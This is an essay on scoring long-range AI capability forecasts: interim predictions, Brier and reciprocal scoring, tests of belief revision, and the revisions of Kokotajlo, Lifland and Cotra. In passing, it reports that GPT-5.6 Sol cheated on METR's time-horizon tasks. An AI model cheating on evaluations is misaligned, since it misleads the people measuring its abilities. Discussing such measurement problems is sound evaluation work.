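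However, next-step scores provide little evidence about the accuracy of the distant part of a forecast. If two models make the same forecast for each coming year but different forecasts for 2050, their scores will be identical until their next-step forecasts differ.

### Registering interim predictions

A model with a distant final output can also make predictions that can be checked sooner. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a revenue extrapolation that starts from about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies and grows 4.1-fold annually, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The same extrapolation gives $82 billion for the end of 2026. The simple model in the August 2026 update also makes near-term predictions. It uses Kokotajlo's median estimates that AI made coding twice as fast as normal by that month and that the gain above normal speed doubles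 every five months. Coding should therefore be three times as fast as normal in January 2027 and five times as fast in June. The Automated Coder arrives when coding is 20 times as fast, which the model predicts for May 2028.

Ajeya Cotra registered a forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026. She expected the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She reviewed the forecast less than two months later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, so more than half of the doublings she expected by December had already happened.

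Her forecast was precise enough to score, but METR's later measurements are too imprecise to settle whether it was much too conservative, as she said. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 17 hours is below her median. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, which is below her 20th percentile, and 71 hours if METR leaves the cheating out, which is well above her 80th.

The choice of questions can also decide who wins. Suppose Fast gives a 90% chance that AI will pass each of several benchmark thresholds, and Slow gives 50%. Fast gives 60% to a fourfold rise in revenue and 50% to a trial finding that AI doubles research speed, while Slow gives 20% and 10%. AI then passes all the benchmark thresholds, but neither of the other events happens:

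| Questions scored | Fast: mean Brier score | Slow: mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Two benchmarks, revenue, research speed | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Four benchmarks, revenue, research speed | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Adding two benchmarks reverses the ranking, although neither model has changed. Weighting the questions by category can do the same, as it could when AI Futures Project calculated its pace multiplier. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes one partial remedy, which is to rank the forecasting site's users by how much more accurate they were than the crowd. This accounts for differences in question difficulty, but question writers can still choose questions that suit a particular view.

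People disagree about which measures belong on the list. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters should use data on real work inside AI companies. He reports that the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or extensions of METR's trend predicted. Scoring with his measure instead of METR's horizons would therefore favor models that predict slower progress. His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

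### Predicting other forecasters

Some forecasts can't be checked against an outcome, such as forecasts of how a policy would change a risk in 2100. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposed rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The reasoning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, is that if each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to give.

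Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that resolved. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This shows that reciprocal scoring can make people work as hard as a real score does, but not that their answers about the distant future are right, since an experiment can only check questions that resolve.

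Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggested using such measures more widely. People would be scored on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments of which questions are informative, which explanations are insightful and which ways of reducing a risk are most effective.

The weakness of this method is that it rewards forecasters for agreeing. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 40% chance but expects the other group's median to be 10%, and the penalty is the squared difference. If that expectation is right, reporting 40% brings a penalty of 0.09 and reporting 10% brings none, so a forecaster who has noticed something the others missed gets the best score by leaving it out of the forecast.

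The answer also depends on which group the forecasters have to predict. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI risk, a perfect prediction would have been 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Choosing the group with the better record doesn't fully solve this, because records come from short-range questions, and skill on those may not carry over even to other short-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions. But in a test about a year earlier, it reports, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does.

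### Testing the revisions

Revisions to a forecast can reveal faults before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance today but expects to give it 60% next year, the 40% already contradicts the forecaster's own expectations. A coherent forecaster's probability for a fixed event can rise or fall as evidence arrives, but the change the forecaster expects, averaged over the possible evidence, is zero.

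The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this into a test of how far beliefs move. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a coherent forecaster,

average movement = average reduction in uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster starts at 30%, where uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and then learns the answer. The probability rises to 100% three times in ten, a movement of 0.7² = 0.49, and falls to 0% seven times in ten, a movement of 0.3² = 0.09. The average movement is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which equals the uncertainty removed.

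Now suppose a forecaster goes from 30% to 15%, then 35%, then 60%. The movement adds up to 0.125, but uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.24. Someone whose forecasts usually moved this much without gaining certainty would be overreacting to news. Too little movement for the certainty gained suggests underreaction. The equation holds only on average, so a convincing test needs many questions.

Uncertainty about a date behaves similarly. A reader asked AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should narrow its forecast for automated coding. The group replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily grow if the likely date moved later.

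The test applies to probabilities, but most published histories of AI forecasts consist of median dates. Medians can drift predictably even when the forecasts are sound. If AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is always 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later for each year without AGI.

A median can also jump while beliefs barely change. Suppose a forecast gives AGI a 45% chance by 2035 and another 5% between then and 2070, so the median is 2070. Moving five percentage points from after 2070 to before 2035 makes the median 35 years earlier, but the movement in the probability for 2035, measured as the squared change, is only 0.0025.

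### Metaculus and the expert surveys

Both problems affect the best-known evidence that forecasts have moved. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for its "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI went from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for the automation of all jobs moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

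Forecasts could shift repeatedly in one direction because forecasters kept underreacting, because there was a real run of surprising advances, or because different people were answering. If forecasters were underreacting, someone who noticed the pattern in time could have beaten them by moving further. To distinguish these explanations, an analyst would need each person's probabilities for fixed dates.

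Forecasts also depend on how the question defines AI. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Switching from one question to the other in a headline would make forecasts appear to change by four years even if nobody had changed their mind. In the expert surveys, Sarma and colleagues note, different wordings of the same definition move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole shift to 2047.

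### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates since 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland have explained their revisions in unusual detail, which makes it possible to see how much of the movement came from evidence. These are their published medians, with the December 2025 dates as they gave them in April 2026:

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) |
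| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder, at the fastest feasible pace |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher, with no deliberate slowdown |

The forecast dates moved later and then earlier, so they show no steady drift. The two men share data and a model, so their forecasts are closer to one series of revisions than two independent ones.

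The event being forecast also changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined both the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher by ability, as matching the best human at the job but working faster and more cheaply. The 2026 definitions depend on whether a company would rather keep its people or its AI. Lifland considers the superhuman coder somewhat harder to achieve than the Automated Coder, so the first two rows understate how much later his forecasts became.

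The delay in December came mostly from the new model and little from slower growth in measured horizons. The April 2026 revision had several causes. Kokotajlo and colleagues had evidence from newly tested systems, but they also switched to METR's revised horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon the Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 of the doublings required, or about six months at his new doubling rate. His median moved by about a year and a half, so roughly a third of the change may have come from his judgement about a threshold that nobody can yet measure.

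In August, the forecasters added two methods, based on coding speed-up and revenue. They also settled what they were forecasting. AI Futures Project admitted that its documents had implied the forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays, while some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Anyone who scores the earlier dates will have to guess whether they allow for those delays.

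The November revision came closest to a pure response to evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

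Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November. Its log score is below −3.2, which is a bad miss. This is the kind of test Dawid had in mind, because the model forecast the next step and the result came within three months.

The result is much less certain than the score suggests, though. The 1.7 matches 2^0.8, and applying the same calculation to METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

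In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought many people were making an update they should have made earlier. He asked what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. If he is right, the revision was partly predictable, which suggests the forecasts were incoherent. The forecasters could reply that company statements deserve less weight than an outside assessment. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

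Later beliefs are a poor substitute for outcomes when scoring a forecast, as Lifland's view of his own record shows. In August he was glad that the median he set in 2025 was 2030, later than his model's December 2028, because 2030 then looked more accurate. By November he expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027, which made the model's earlier date look more accurate.

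### What a usable record contains

Much of this untangling would be unnecessary if forecasters kept better records, starting with a copy of the model's code that nobody edits after publication. AI Futures Project comes close, with a dated page for each author's forecast and a list of changes to the model. It has not always been so careful, and in 2025 a member of the team apologised for updating the timelines forecast without announcing it.

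The inputs also need dates, like those given for METR's original and revised time horizons. In August, one of AI Futures Project's forecasters disclosed that the model's input data had not changed since December, which is a useful warning for anyone who reruns it.

Forecasters should also name their data sources, including the ones readers can't see. Kokotajlo's estimate of the coding speed-up drew on a METR study, a survey of Anthropic's staff and a private estimate by another researcher. METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

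Cotra's percentiles are a good example for interim predictions to follow because they show how surprised she would be by each result. In January 2026, AI Futures Project invited the public to predict the year's benchmark scores, revenue, research speed-up and public opinion. Forecasters who chose the parameters of a long-range model could answer the same questions with the model's output, which would let others score the model separately from its authors' judgement.

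Rules for revising forecasts are the least developed part of scoring these models. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to update every quarter, which at least prevents forecasters from revising only when the news suits them. The November update came early because the matter seemed urgent. Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers agree in advance on what would trigger a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

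A rule should also cover revisions. The forecaster would first run the frozen model on the new data, then change the model, then change any definitions, and publish the date each step gives. The old forecast would stay on the record and continue to be scored. Lifland and colleagues did something like the first step in November. They kept the model and its parameter ranges, and discarded every simulated history that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining histories gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, while their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. But fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's August histories had reached the estimated speed-up, so the result depends on outcomes that the forecasters had considered least likely. They looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion.
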